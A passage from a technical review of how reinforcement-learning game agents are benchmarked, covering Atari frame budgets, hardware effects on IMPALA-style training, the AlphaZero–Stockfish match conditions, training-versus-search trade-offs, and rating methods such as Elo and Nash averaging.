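| DreamerV3 | 833% | 49 | 0.113 |
| MEME | 831% | 51 | 0.031 |

DreamerV3 and MEME have the best medians, and MEME also has by far the smallest shortfall. BTR with RISE comes close, and Clark and colleagues believe it is the strongest agent that a single high-end desktop can train within a day. That day covers one run on one game. Three runs on each of 57 games would take 171 days if each took a full day, which explains why they tested most of their design choices on five games.

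A frame count also leaves out any data used to pretrain parts of an agent. RISE uses a fixed network that was pretrained to classify photographs, and the 200 million frames don't include those photographs. When Clark and colleagues used simple shrunken screens instead of this network, RISE still improved on BTR, but by less.

Some researchers also restrict the agent to playing one copy of the game at a time. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) trained their agent, Wayfarer, this way for 200 million frames on ten games that had been hard for earlier agents. Wayfarer discovers "options", which are skills that last for many decisions, such as crossing a room, and then learns when to use them. Its median score was 69% of the human reference. It beat Rainbow and another single-copy agent, IQN, and roughly matched DreamerV3, which collects experience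 from several copies at once.

The restriction affects the ranking. BTR with RISE also plays many copies of the game in parallel, and its scores in the table by Clark and colleagues give a median of about 86% on the same ten games. This is a rough comparison because the two papers average scores differently. The two agents also have different strengths. Wayfarer made its largest gains on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where BTR with RISE scored 0 and 154, respectively. A human gets 69,571 on Private Eye.

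### MR.Q at 10 million frames

A budget of 10 million frames makes experiments about 20 times shorter than a budget of 200 million. Fujimoto and colleagues used the smaller budget for MR.Q, an agent that learns to predict rewards and future situations. MR.Q uses these predictions only to build a better internal description of the game, and does not train on imagined play as DreamerV3 does. They ran it ten times on each of 57 Atari games, with the same settings they used on three robot-control benchmarks.

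With equal numbers of training frames, MR.Q beat DQN, Rainbow and PPO on average, and DreamerV3 beat MR.Q. DreamerV3's network has 40 times as many parameters as MR.Q's, and Fujimoto and colleagues report that MR.Q trains substantially faster. The ranking therefore doesn't show which agent would perform better with equal training time.

The comparison with Rainbow has the same problem in reverse. MR.Q makes one update per decision, using 256 stored examples, while Rainbow makes one update every four decisions, using 32. Over 2.5 million decisions, MR.Q trains on 640 million examples and Rainbow on 20 million. Rainbow was also designed for 200 million frames, so a test at 10 million measures it early in its training. Rainbow still beat MR.Q on some games, including Breakout (41 points to 34) and Beam Rider (5,982 to 2,299).

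Fujimoto and colleagues' win over PPO is weak evidence. Their PPO scored 896 on Crazy Climber and 2,000 on Atlantis, where random play earns 10,780 and 12,850. A short training budget can't explain scores so far below random play. A fault in the set-up is a likelier explanation, because they used the default settings of Stable Baselines3, whose PPO scored 881,192 on Atlantis in tests by Hundal and colleagues.

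### Two hours of play

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* named EfficientZero V2 the best agent on Atari 100k in July 2025. EfficientZero V2 searches through possible futures before every decision, using more computation to get more from each frame.

None of the newer agents is clearly best across games. On ten of the games in *NASDAQ*'s comparison, DreamerV3 had the highest average on four, NASDAQ and an improved Rainbow on two each, and MR.Q and SPR on one each. Many of these leads are too small to distinguish from noise. On Freeway, over five runs, SPR averaged 21 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 30) and MR.Q averaged 19 (6 to 31).

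Because each run uses so little play, researchers can produce better statistics. *From Observations to Events* (2026) reports the probability that its agents beat each rival on a randomly chosen game, along with averages and their intervals. These figures show whether a lead is spread across many games or comes from a few.

### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

The agents that beat professionals at Dota 2 and StarCraft II used training budgets that few outsiders could match. Berner and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI Five took about 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations per second for one day. A single Nvidia A100, the card used in Huang and colleagues' experiments, would need nearly seven years at its theoretical peak speed to do the same computation.

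That total includes compute used while the design was still changing. During those ten months, OpenAI repeatedly altered the network and the game's settings and carried the trained agent over each time. The developers then used about 150 petaflop/s-days to train a new agent from scratch with the final design, and it won more than 98% of its games against the original. Developing an agent can therefore take five times as much compute as reproducing it, and a paper should state which figure it reports.

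DeepMind trained 12 AlphaStar agents together for 44 days, using 32 of Google's specialised TPU chips for each agent. That comes to about 17,000 chip-days, or 46 years on one chip. The agents first learned by imitating human players in nearly a million recorded games, and chip-days don't measure this use of human data.

Outsiders can check a good deal without this hardware. Korzekwa tested claims about AlphaStar's speed using only its replays. Researchers can also connect their own agents to StarCraft II through a public interface and test parts of the method on a smaller scale. But they can't test whether a second full run would reach the same strength, or which parts of the design were necessary. Neither company released its finished agent, so they can't measure it against new opponents either. For results on this scale, readers have to rely on the developers' own runs, and there were few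 of these for the full OpenAI Five design.

### How hardware changes what an agent learns

More hardware does more than shorten training. In many actor-learner systems, it changes the data that the agent learns from, even if every published setting stays the same. IMPALA, a widely used design from DeepMind, works as follows:

1. Each actor copies the current policy from the learner and plays a fixed number of decisions, called a trajectory.
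2. The actor puts the trajectory in a queue.
3. The learner takes a batch of trajectories from the queue, updates the policy and sends the new version to the actors.

The actors and the learner don't wait for each other, so the policy can change while an actor is in the middle of a trajectory. The start of the trajectory then comes from an older policy than the end. IMPALA corrects imperfectly for old data by giving less weight to actions that the current policy has become less likely to choose.

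The speed of the computer determines how often this happens. While one actor plays a trajectory, all the others finish one too. If the learner keeps up, then

policy changes per trajectory ≈ number of actors ÷ trajectories in a batch

With 80 actors and batches of 8, the policy changes about 10 times per trajectory, and with 40 actors about 5 times. If the learner can't keep up with the actors, its speed limits the policy to fewer changes.

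Huang and colleagues measured the effect with monobeast, a public version of IMPALA. To magnify it, they used trajectories of 240 decisions instead of 20 and batches of 8 instead of 32. In one set of runs, they made the learner pause for one second after each update to imitate slower hardware.

| Set-up | Average policy changes per trajectory |
|---|---|
| 80 actor threads | 12 to 13 |
| 40 actor threads | 8 |
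| 80 actor threads, learner slowed by one second | 1 |

The learning curves with and without the pause differed noticeably over ten seeds, although the algorithm's settings were identical. The test covered only Pong, under conditions designed to cause trouble. With its normal settings, monobeast reached similar scores on two quite different computers.

Another public system, moolib, was less robust. Huang and colleagues followed its instructions for scaling up from one graphics card to eight, which also raised the number of parallel games from 256 to 2,048. Training on 200 million frames took 27 minutes, but the median score fell to 28.5% of the human reference, from about 140% on one card. They suspected that the extra parallel games caused the drop and went back to 256. Even then, moolib's learning curves on some games differed between one card and eight.

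### Cleanba's remedy and its price

Huang and colleagues built Cleanba to remove this dependence on hardware. They treat the number of parallel games as a setting of the algorithm, independent of the number of processor cores. The same 128 games can then run on ten cores or forty, with only the speed changing.

They also make actors and learner wait for each other once per round:

| Round | Actors play with | Learner studies | Learner produces |
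|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy 1 | Nothing yet | – |
| 2 | Policy 1 | Play from round 1 | Policy 2 |
| 3 | Policy 2 | Play from round 2 | Policy 3 |
| 4 | Policy 3 | Play from round 3 | Policy 4 |

From round 3 onwards, the learner trains on trajectories from the policy version just before the current one, and no trajectory mixes two versions. If the learner slows down by a second, the actors wait, so the run takes longer but still uses data from the same policies.

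Huang and colleagues tested Cleanba on 57 Atari games with 200 million frames and three runs per game, following the protocol of Machado and colleagues. Its learning curves were similar on one A100 GPU with 10 CPU cores and on eight A100s with 46 cores. Cleanba's versions of IMPALA and PPO reached a median human-normalized score of about 165%, the same as monobeast.

Cleanba trained quickly despite the waiting. On one graphics card, its IMPALA was 6.8 times as fast as monobeast and 1.2 times as fast as moolib. With eight cards, it was twice as fast as moolib and five times as fast as monobeast, which can use only one card. These figures don't measure how much waiting slows training, because much of the lead over monobeast comes from running the actors' networks on the graphics card.

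Huang and colleagues compared Cleanba's design, which overlaps acting and learning, with a fully synchronous one. In the synchronous design, actors wait while the learner updates the policy, so the data are always current. IMPALA learned equally well under both, so the overlap saved time without hurting learning. PPO ran faster with Cleanba's design but learned less from each frame, which cancelled the benefit. Huang and colleagues suspect this happens because PPO makes 16 updates per batch and IMPALA only 4, so PPO's policy moves further from the one that collected the data. Other PPO settings might avoid this problem.

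Chance differences between runs can also look like a hardware effect. In one set of three moolib runs, scores on Asteroids were unusually high. Ten further runs gave lower scores, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the first three had probably been lucky. Attributing a difference in scores between two computers to hardware therefore requires repeated runs on both.

### What to state so that others can match a budget

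- Frames and decisions, summed over all parallel games, with the total frame skip. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) discloses its effective skip of 16, for example, so a reader can convert its decisions into frames.
- The number of parallel games, the trajectory length and the batch size, listed separately from the number of processor cores.
- The number of gradient updates and the examples in each. Dividing the total examples by the number of decisions shows how hard the agent worked on each piece of experience.
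- The age of the data. Each actor can record the policy's version number at the start and end of a trajectory, as Huang and colleagues did. The average and the spread show whether another computer reproduces the same conditions.
- Hours per run, with the model and number of graphics cards, the number of processor cores and how many runs shared the machine.
- Anything learned beforehand, such as a network trained on photographs or a set of human games.
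- The cost of the whole project, including tuning and failed runs, next to the cost of one final run.
- Scores at several points in training, such as 10, 50 and 200 million frames, plotted against both frames and hours. A team with a smaller budget can then compare its agent at the point it can afford.

Developers can also check their own system before publishing by slowing the learner by a second per update, as Huang and colleagues did, and training again with several seeds. If the learning curves per frame differ from those of the original runs, the result depends on hardware speed, and another team will need to match the age of the data as well as the settings.

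## Setting the computing power allowed during play

An Atari agent usually needs only one pass through its network to choose an action, so it uses little computing power after training. Chess and Go programs search before each move, trying out possible moves, the opponent's replies and further moves after those. Longer searches and faster hardware usually make a program stronger, so a published rating describes its strength only for the thinking time and hardware used to measure it.

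Which of two programs is stronger can depend on how much time they have per move. Suppose program A is 150 Elo points behind program B at one second per move, but gains 70 points each time the limit doubles, while B gains 40. A catches up after five doublings, at 32 seconds per move. B would therefore win a match at one second per move, and A would win a match at one minute per move.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish at one minute a move

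*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) entirely through self-play. In chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, an open-source engine that had won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in 2016. It won 28 and drew 72.

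Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which skips any line of play it can prove is worse than one already found, and scored positions with a formula that people had written and tuned. It examined about 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero used Monte Carlo tree search, with a neural network picking out promising moves and estimating who was winning. It examined only 80,000 positions a second but chose them more carefully. When Silver and colleagues varied the thinking time, AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did.

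In the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8, each program had exactly one minute per move and could not compute during its opponent's turn. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with a 1 GB hash table, which stores positions the engine has already analysed. AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs. Silver and colleagues describe an opening book, a stored collection of good first moves, as a normal part of a chess program, but they do not say whether Stockfish had one in this match.

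Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to most of these settings in a statement that Doggers published in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. He said Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into recognising critical positions and spending extra time on them, which is useless when every move gets one minute. The version was a year old and ran on more threads than anyone had tested properly, with a hash table far too small for that many threads. A contributor to the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* estimated that, at 70 million positions a second and 10 bytes per entry, Stockfish would write 700 MB of entries every second and overwrite the whole table dozens of times during a single move.

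Other critics objected to the hardware. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura told Doggers that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. This confuses the hardware used for training with the hardware used in the match. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's training games, but only four in the match. Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, made a more careful version of the argument in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017). He pointed out that engines at TCEC competed on the same processor at the time. He also complained that DeepMind had released no code and that all ten published games were wins for AlphaZero, so nobody could look for its weaknesses.

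### The 2018 rematch

A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a match under conditions much closer to those of TCEC. Some of the settings in this table come from the Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero* page and news reports from the time.

| Setting | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
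| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tables | Not stated | Perfect play with six pieces or fewer |
| Opening book | Not stated | None in the main match |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 cores |
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

AlphaZero still won clearly in 2018, but by a smaller margin. Its score fell from 64% in 2017 to 57.45%, which corresponds to a drop in its Elo lead from 100 points to 52. Albert Silver (2018), in *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, a report for the news site ChessBase, calls the result roughly unchanged and gives a lead of 104 points, but that figure doesn't match 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games. If the games were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 68 to 134 points for the first match and 44 to 60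 for the second, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop.

Stockfish's better conditions and the longer thinking time are both likely causes. Strong programs draw more often when they have more time, and Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess. Since they changed several settings at once, the two matches can't show how much each mattered.

The 2018 study also included extra matches that addressed specific objections. AlphaZero beat a January 2018 development version of Stockfish, won a match that started from the 2016 TCEC opening positions, and beat a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018), the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had the black pieces. Some of these wins were due to the test's design. A book that always gives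 the same moves would have produced the same games repeatedly, so DeepMind made AlphaZero's opening moves slightly random, and AlphaZero lost more games as a result.

Stockfish could now use its time management, while AlphaZero used a much cruder rule, spending a twentieth of its remaining time on each move. With three hours on the clock, that is nine minutes for the first move. DeepMind published pseudocode and 210 of the games but not the program, so outsiders had to build their own version, the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), to test the method.

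### What time odds can and can't settle

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero a tenth of Stockfish's time, 18 minutes per game plus 1.5 seconds per move. AlphaZero examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined and still won the match. Pete reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero.

The matches in which AlphaZero had less time than its opponent are the best available answer to the complaint about hardware, because cutting a program's time to a tenth has nearly the same effect as running it on chips a tenth as fast. A critic who thinks the TPUs gave AlphaZero an unfair advantage would have to argue that the advantage was more than tenfold. If it was much larger than that, correcting for it would have changed the winner, since AlphaZero lost when its opponent had 30 times as much time.

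The matches cannot show which program would win on equal hardware, because "equal hardware" has no definite meaning for these two programs. Silver and colleagues explain that Stockfish can't use TPUs or graphics cards, while AlphaZero is designed for those chips rather than for ordinary processors. Running both programs on identical machines would not solve this problem. Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero, said in the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018) that the games ran on machines with 44 cores and four TPUs. Stockfish could not use the TPUs, and Lai said that AlphaZero had 44 cores only because the machine came with them.

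An organiser could instead match the two sides on price, electricity or calculations per second, and each choice would lead to different hardware. The price of a TPU is hard to establish, since Google did not sell them. David Silver and colleagues compare a first-generation TPU with a Titan V graphics card, which runs neural networks at a similar speed, and Albert Silver adds that a $1,200 card performed nearly as well as the Titan V. By these comparisons, AlphaZero's hardware was expensive but not a supercomputer. They don't show how many processor cores Stockfish should have had for a fair match.

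The more useful result is a pair of curves showing each program's strength at several thinking times on named hardware. Readers can then decide how much thinking time on one program's hardware should count as equal to a given time on the other's, and see which program is stronger on those terms.

### How tournaments and rating lists choose hardware

Every season, the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) has to decide how much graphics-card power to allow neural-network engines relative to the processor power given to other engines. When many neural-network engines joined, the organisers put them on a separate computer with graphics cards. For Season 13, Chessdom, the site that runs the championship, wrote that the chosen cards would not overpower the other engines, and that experts in its chat estimated the cards' speed at about 35% of AlphaZero's. John Kominek, in the forum thread *TCEC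 S24 hardware*, recalls that both kinds of engine shared one machine from Season 23. By 2025, they were on separate machines again, as Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025) shows.

| TCEC hardware | Engines on ordinary processors | Engines on graphics cards |
|---|---|---|
| Season 13 | 44 cores | 2 GTX 1080 Ti |
| Until May 2025 | 52 cores | 2 A100 |
| From May 2025 | 256 cores | 8 RTX 5090 |

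The 2025 upgrade gave ordinary engines about five times as many processor cores and graphics cards with almost 13 times as many computing units. Core counts are a crude way to compare different chips, but the upgrade probably helped one kind of engine more than the other. When it took effect, Stockfish was rated 3,728 and Lc0 3,693. With a 35-point lead, Stockfish would be expected to score 55% against Lc0, which is close enough that a different allocation of hardware might reverse their ranking.

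TCEC also varies the time limit by stage. One version of its rules allows 30 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move in the lower divisions, and 120 minutes plus 15 seconds in the Superfinal. A more recent Superfinal used 120 minutes plus 12 seconds. Stockfish won the Season 29 Superfinal, its 12th title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Unlike the version AlphaZero beat, Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small neural network built to run fast on ordinary processors.

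Volunteers play the games for rating lists on many different computers, so the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) adjust time limits to match a reference machine. The main list has long used the equivalent of 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop processor from 2013. Testers measure the speed of their own computer and adjust the clock, so someone with a machine twice as fast allows 7.5 minutes. This works well between ordinary processors, but not for an engine that relies on a graphics card, because the speed of the tester's processor is a poor guide to how fast that engine will run.

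### Exchanging training for search

Computing power used in training can replace some of the computing power used during play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) reports how much, using AlphaZero-style agents that play Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides. Hex can be played on a board of any size, so Jones could make the game harder in small steps, from 3×3 to 9×9, and train many agents with different amounts of computing power on each size.

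On every board, agents with very little training played badly, and strength then rose steadily with more training until it levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, whatever the size of the board. Doubling the compute therefore added about 150 points, enough to score 70% against an agent trained with half as much.

Only the compute needed for perfect play changed with board size, and it grew about sevenfold with each step up. Six steps, from 3×3 to 9×9, therefore multiply it by nearly 118,000 (7⁶). Because the increase is so regular, researchers can run experiments on small boards, which take little compute, and predict how much a larger board will need.

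The agents had trained with searches of 64 positions per move, and Jones then tested them with smaller and larger searches. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses some of his data, reports that one of his networks needs about 4 million calculations per position, so a search of 64 positions takes about 264 million. Because the training stays the same in this test, all differences in strength come from the search.

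Ten times as much training compute made up for about 15 times less compute during play. For example, an agent that searches 1,500 positions per move would play about as well as one that searches 100 but had ten times the training compute. This trade-off ends when the search is down to a single position, the minimum.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much the agent will play. If training costs T and all the play costs P, then the agent with more training is cheaper overall when

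10T + P ÷ 15 < T + P

which means that P has to be more than about 9.6 times T. An engine that millions of people use for years may pass that point, but an agent that plays a few hundred test games for a paper never will. The trade also means that matching only one of the two budgets isn't enough for a fair comparison. Two agents with identical searches may differ tenfold in training, and two with identical training may differ 15-fold in search.

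Later work supports the rising part of the curve in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling for Connect Four and Pentago, and that strength also grew predictably with the size of the network. They describe the same pattern as a power law. If an agent's odds of winning are proportional to a strength γ, then its Elo rating is proportional to the logarithm of γ. Jones's 500 points per tenfold increase therefore mean that γ grows in proportion to

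compute^1.25

and ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 18. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* itself looks for the cause, and finds that a few positions come up very often in AlphaZero's games while most are rare. The exchange rate of 10 for 15 comes from Hex alone, so it may be different in chess or Go, where no program is known to play perfectly.

### Agents inside commercial games

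A console game leaves almost no computing power for its agents. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that decides where the goalkeeper should stand in the football game EA SPORTS FC 25. Because the rest of the game needs the same processor, the agent has only 200 microseconds per decision to collect the observation, run the network and return the action. At 60 frames a second, that is 1.2% of one frame. In that time, AlphaZero on its four TPUs would have examined about 12 positions. Shin and colleagues' Doom agent, which needed about 2 milliseconds per decision, would have taken ten times too long.

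Sestini and colleagues' goalkeeper doesn't search. Its network has about 300,000 parameters and takes 170 microseconds to run on the weakest hardware they tested. The goalkeeper saved 10% more shots than the hand-written system it replaced, and playtesters found it more believable.

In Battlefield 6, a shooter in which an agent steers soldiers around obstacles, collecting the observation takes longer than running the network. Sestini and colleagues compared two ways for the agent to perceive its surroundings. Casting 24 rays to find nearby obstacles took about 27 microseconds, while cutting a 50×50 map out of data the game had already stored took 14. Agents trained with either method reached their targets about equally often, so the developers chose the map. But the map leaves out upper floors, moving obstacles and destroyed buildings, so the time limit restricts what the agent can perceive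 as well as how much computation it can do. A soldier with the new movement system won 11 of 20 test duels against a hand-written opponent, about what would be expected between equal players.

Jones's exchange suggests moving computation from play into training, and Sestini and colleagues propose one way to do this. Many algorithms train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that judges them. Only the actor has to run in the finished game, so the critic can be much larger. But training time is also limited in a game studio, because the game changes daily and developers want a new agent by morning. The goalkeeper's training originally took up to four days, and the team had to cut it to about 12 hours.

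The score of an agent meant to run inside a released game should be reported with its decision time on the slowest machine the game supports, including the time to collect observations. A research agent that scores higher on a fast graphics card may be too slow to use in the game.

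## Choosing the opponents an agent is tested against

Two agents' win rates are comparable only if they played the same opponents, even when they have the same clock, hardware and training budget. An agent that wins 95% of its games may have played a simple script, its own earlier versions or a world champion.

### What a win against each kind of opponent shows

| Opponent | Why testers use it | What a high win rate can hide |
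|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | Plays any number of games and never adapts | The agent may know one trick that beats the script |
| Earlier versions of the agent | Exist at every level of strength | All versions may share a weakness |
| Other programs | Other teams can rerun the match | The result may depend on one version or setting |
| Ladder players (ranked online play) | Bring many styles of play | Few of them study the agent |
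| Professionals | Play at the highest human level | They play too few games for a precise estimate |
| An agent trained to beat it | Searches for weaknesses | A failed search doesn't prove that there are none |

Scripted opponents require the fewest resources and are the easiest to exploit, as shown by the Street Fighter II agent that beat one character but failed against most of the others.

Earlier versions of an agent are useful opponents for tracking its progress. Berner and colleagues rated OpenAI Five during training against a fixed pool of reference agents, using TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. On their scale, a random agent scored 0 and a gap of about 8.3 points meant an 80% win rate. They rated every version on the final release of Dota 2, so the older versions, which had trained on earlier releases, probably look weaker than they were.

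Testing a self-play agent only against its latest version can miss a loss of skill. DeepMind found that such an agent may keep improving against its current self while forgetting how to beat an older one. It can then cycle through strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Suppose agent A beats agent B in 70% of their games, B beats agent C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. If each agent plays the other two equally often, all three average a 50% win rate, and none is better than the others.

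Now add seven more copies of B, so that the pool contains A, C and eight Bs, and let every agent play every other equally often:

A's average = (8 × 70% + 30%) ÷ 9 = 65.6%

C's average = (8 × 30% + 70%) ÷ 9 = 34.4%

A looks much stronger than C, although C still beats A and no agent plays any differently. This can easily happen by accident, for example if a team enters eight saved versions of the same agent in a tournament.

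Elo ratings have the same problem. Ratings fitted to these results put A about 102 points above each B, and C about 102 points below. They predict that A will beat C 76% of the time, but A actually wins 30%. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that fitted Elo ratings match only each player's total wins, not the result of each pairing. Even in the balanced pool, Elo rates all three agents equally and wrongly predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing.

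Real programs form cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues found one in published results for two reduced versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen. One AlphaGo version relied on the value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other on the policy network, which proposes moves.

| Pairing | First player's actual win rate | Elo's prediction | mElo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
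| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from multidimensional Elo (mElo), which Balduzzi and colleagues propose as an extension. It gives each player a rating *r* and, in its simplest form, two further numbers that describe the player's style. The predicted log-odds that A beats B are then

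r_A − r_B + a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

where a₁ and a₂ describe A's style and b₁ and b₂ describe B's. The style terms can make A do well against one opponent and badly against another of the same rating. But mElo doesn't solve the problem of copies. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), someone can still manipulate its ratings by adding duplicates of an agent.

### Nash averaging and its drawbacks

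Balduzzi and colleagues designed a second method, Nash averaging, to ignore copies. It starts from a table of win rates for every pairing and converts each win rate *p* into log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so 70% becomes 0.85 and 30% becomes −0.85. It then sets up a game in which two players each choose a mix of agents from the table and try to beat the other's mix.

This game always has a mix of agents that no other mix can beat on average, called a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, the method uses the most evenly spread one. An agent's Nash average is its average log-odds of winning against that mix.

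In the three-agent example, the mix is one third each of A, B and C, and every agent's Nash average is 0. With eight copies of B, A and C keep their thirds and each copy of B gets one twenty-fourth, so the averages stay at 0. The method adjusts for redundant copies without anyone having to remove them.

If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and the Nash average measures only how well each agent does against it. A small change in results can therefore make ratings jump. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C wins slightly more than half of its games against A, all three agents tie at 0. If A wins slightly more than half, B falls from a tie for first place to the rating of an agent that wins 18% of its games. A few games between A and C could therefore decide B's rating.

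Balduzzi and colleagues also applied Nash averaging to scores on 54 Atari games from 20 players, including a human, learning agents and simple baselines. One side chooses a mix of players, and the other chooses the games that are hardest for them. The human tied for first place with the best agents, and Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the benchmark favoured games that the agents of the time were good at. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* criticises Nash averaging because the result may depend on only a few games, and because users can't give extra weight to games they consider important.

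*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes how a method based on elections works for Atari. Each of 57 games counts as a voter that ranks the agents by average score, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The scores therefore don't need to be on a common scale. However, a ranking ignores margins, so an agent that leads a game by 1 point gets the same vote as one that leads by 10,000.

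All these methods can only reweight the results they are given. If no opponent in the pool exploits an agent's weakness, none of the methods will reveal it, so the full table of results for each pairing is more useful to readers than any single rating.

### Built-in opponents that change with the game

A scripted opponent that comes with a commercial game can change when the developer updates the game. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), for example, a team of agents, each controlling one unit, fights enemy units that the game controls. WhiRL, the research group that made the benchmark, warns on its code page, *SMAC*, that performance is not always comparable between versions of StarCraft II. The group ran the experiments in the original SMAC paper on version 4.6.2, not the later 4.10.

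*Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) used 4.6.2, which it describes as the difficult version, because the benchmark's designers had set the difficulty of each map on it. According to the paper, algorithms should rank in much the same order on 4.10. Even if they do, a new agent's score on 4.10 could look like progress over an older score on 4.6.2 only because 4.10 is easier.

The official difficulty setting can also mislead. SMAC's designers stated that StarCraft II's built-in AI controls the enemy at the "very difficult" level. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the benchmark, describes a test of this claim on three maps. Its developers played random agents against every available difficulty level with the same random seed. The enemies behaved identically each time, and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. Removing the AI player altogether also changed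 nothing. The developers concluded that the built-in AI almost certainly never gives the enemy units orders. The units just follow an initial command to advance and attack, so the differences between game versions probably come from the units themselves, such as their strength or automatic responses.

In full games of StarCraft II, the opponent's difficulty level does matter. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025), which tests language models as players, lists ten levels from Very Easy to Cheat Insane. Only the top three, levels 8 to 10, break the game's rules, and they have "Cheat" in their names. The paper also names the exact patch, 5.0.14.93333, and the map, which anyone repeating the experiment needs along with the difficulty level.

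Game updates also affect matches against people, because the players have moved to the new version. OpenAI switched its agent to a new release of Dota 2 eight days before it played the world champions.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five against people

| Match | Opponents | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, 12 December 2018 | TLO | 5 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaStar, 19 December 2018 | MaNa | 5 wins, 0 losses |
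| AlphaStar, January 2019 | MaNa | 0 wins, 1 loss |
| AlphaStar, online ladder, 2019 | Players who had opted in | Ranked above 99.8% of active players |
| OpenAI Five, 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 wins, 0 losses |
| OpenAI Five Arena, 18–21 April 2019 | 3,193 public teams | 7,215 wins, 42 losses |

The professional matches are too short to give a precise win rate. If the games were independent, the 95% interval for the true win rate would extend down to 48% after a 5–0 result and to 16% after a 2–0 result. The results also depend on the opponents. According to Korzekwa, TLO was not playing his usual race (one of the game's three factions), while MaNa specialises in the race used in the matches and ranks higher than TLO.

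The two professionals also never faced the same opponent twice, because DeepMind had trained a group of agents with different strategies and used a different one in each of the 11 games. A player who loses to an unusual attack normally prepares for it in the next game, but here the next opponent was a different agent. MaNa's only win came in his sixth game, against the version that had to move a camera. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and that agent's shorter training explain its loss better than a flaw that all the agents shared. A longer match against a single agent would have tested this.

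In July 2019, DeepMind moved AlphaStar's testing to the public StarCraft II ladder, under a stricter action cap. AlphaStar played anonymously, and only against players who had agreed to face it. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races.

Anonymity makes the rating more natural because opponents play as they would against anyone else. But it also hides the agent's weaknesses, because people who think they are playing a person don't look for tricks that work on a program. AlphaStar's anonymity was not perfect, since some players tried to work out whether they had met it and posted replays. Even so, the ladder games don't show how often a prepared professional could have exploited the weaknesses that MaNa still saw.

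AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of active players, but its rating came from games against players who had opted in. These volunteers may have been more experienced, more curious or more suspicious than other players, which could have raised or lowered its rating.

OpenAI instead invited the public to play against its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, knowing it was a machine. Berner and colleagues say that beating one champion team doesn't show whether creative or unusual play could consistently exploit the agent, so they opened it to everyone for four days. It won 99.4% of its games. OpenAI counted all 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins, including some that people quit straight after choosing their heroes. Without the abandoned games, the win rate is still 99.0%.

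The agent's 42 losses came against only 29 teams, so some teams must have won more than once. Those teams may have been strong, or they may have found a method that worked repeatedly. Rematches against the agent would have shown which. The average team played just over two games, so most teams had little time to find a weakness.

OpenAI Five's result covers only a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. AlphaStar's final version played the full game of StarCraft II.

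### Measuring the worst case

Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent could win against a fixed agent, compared with perfect play on both sides. With a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1,

exploitability = best average result any opponent can get against the agent − v

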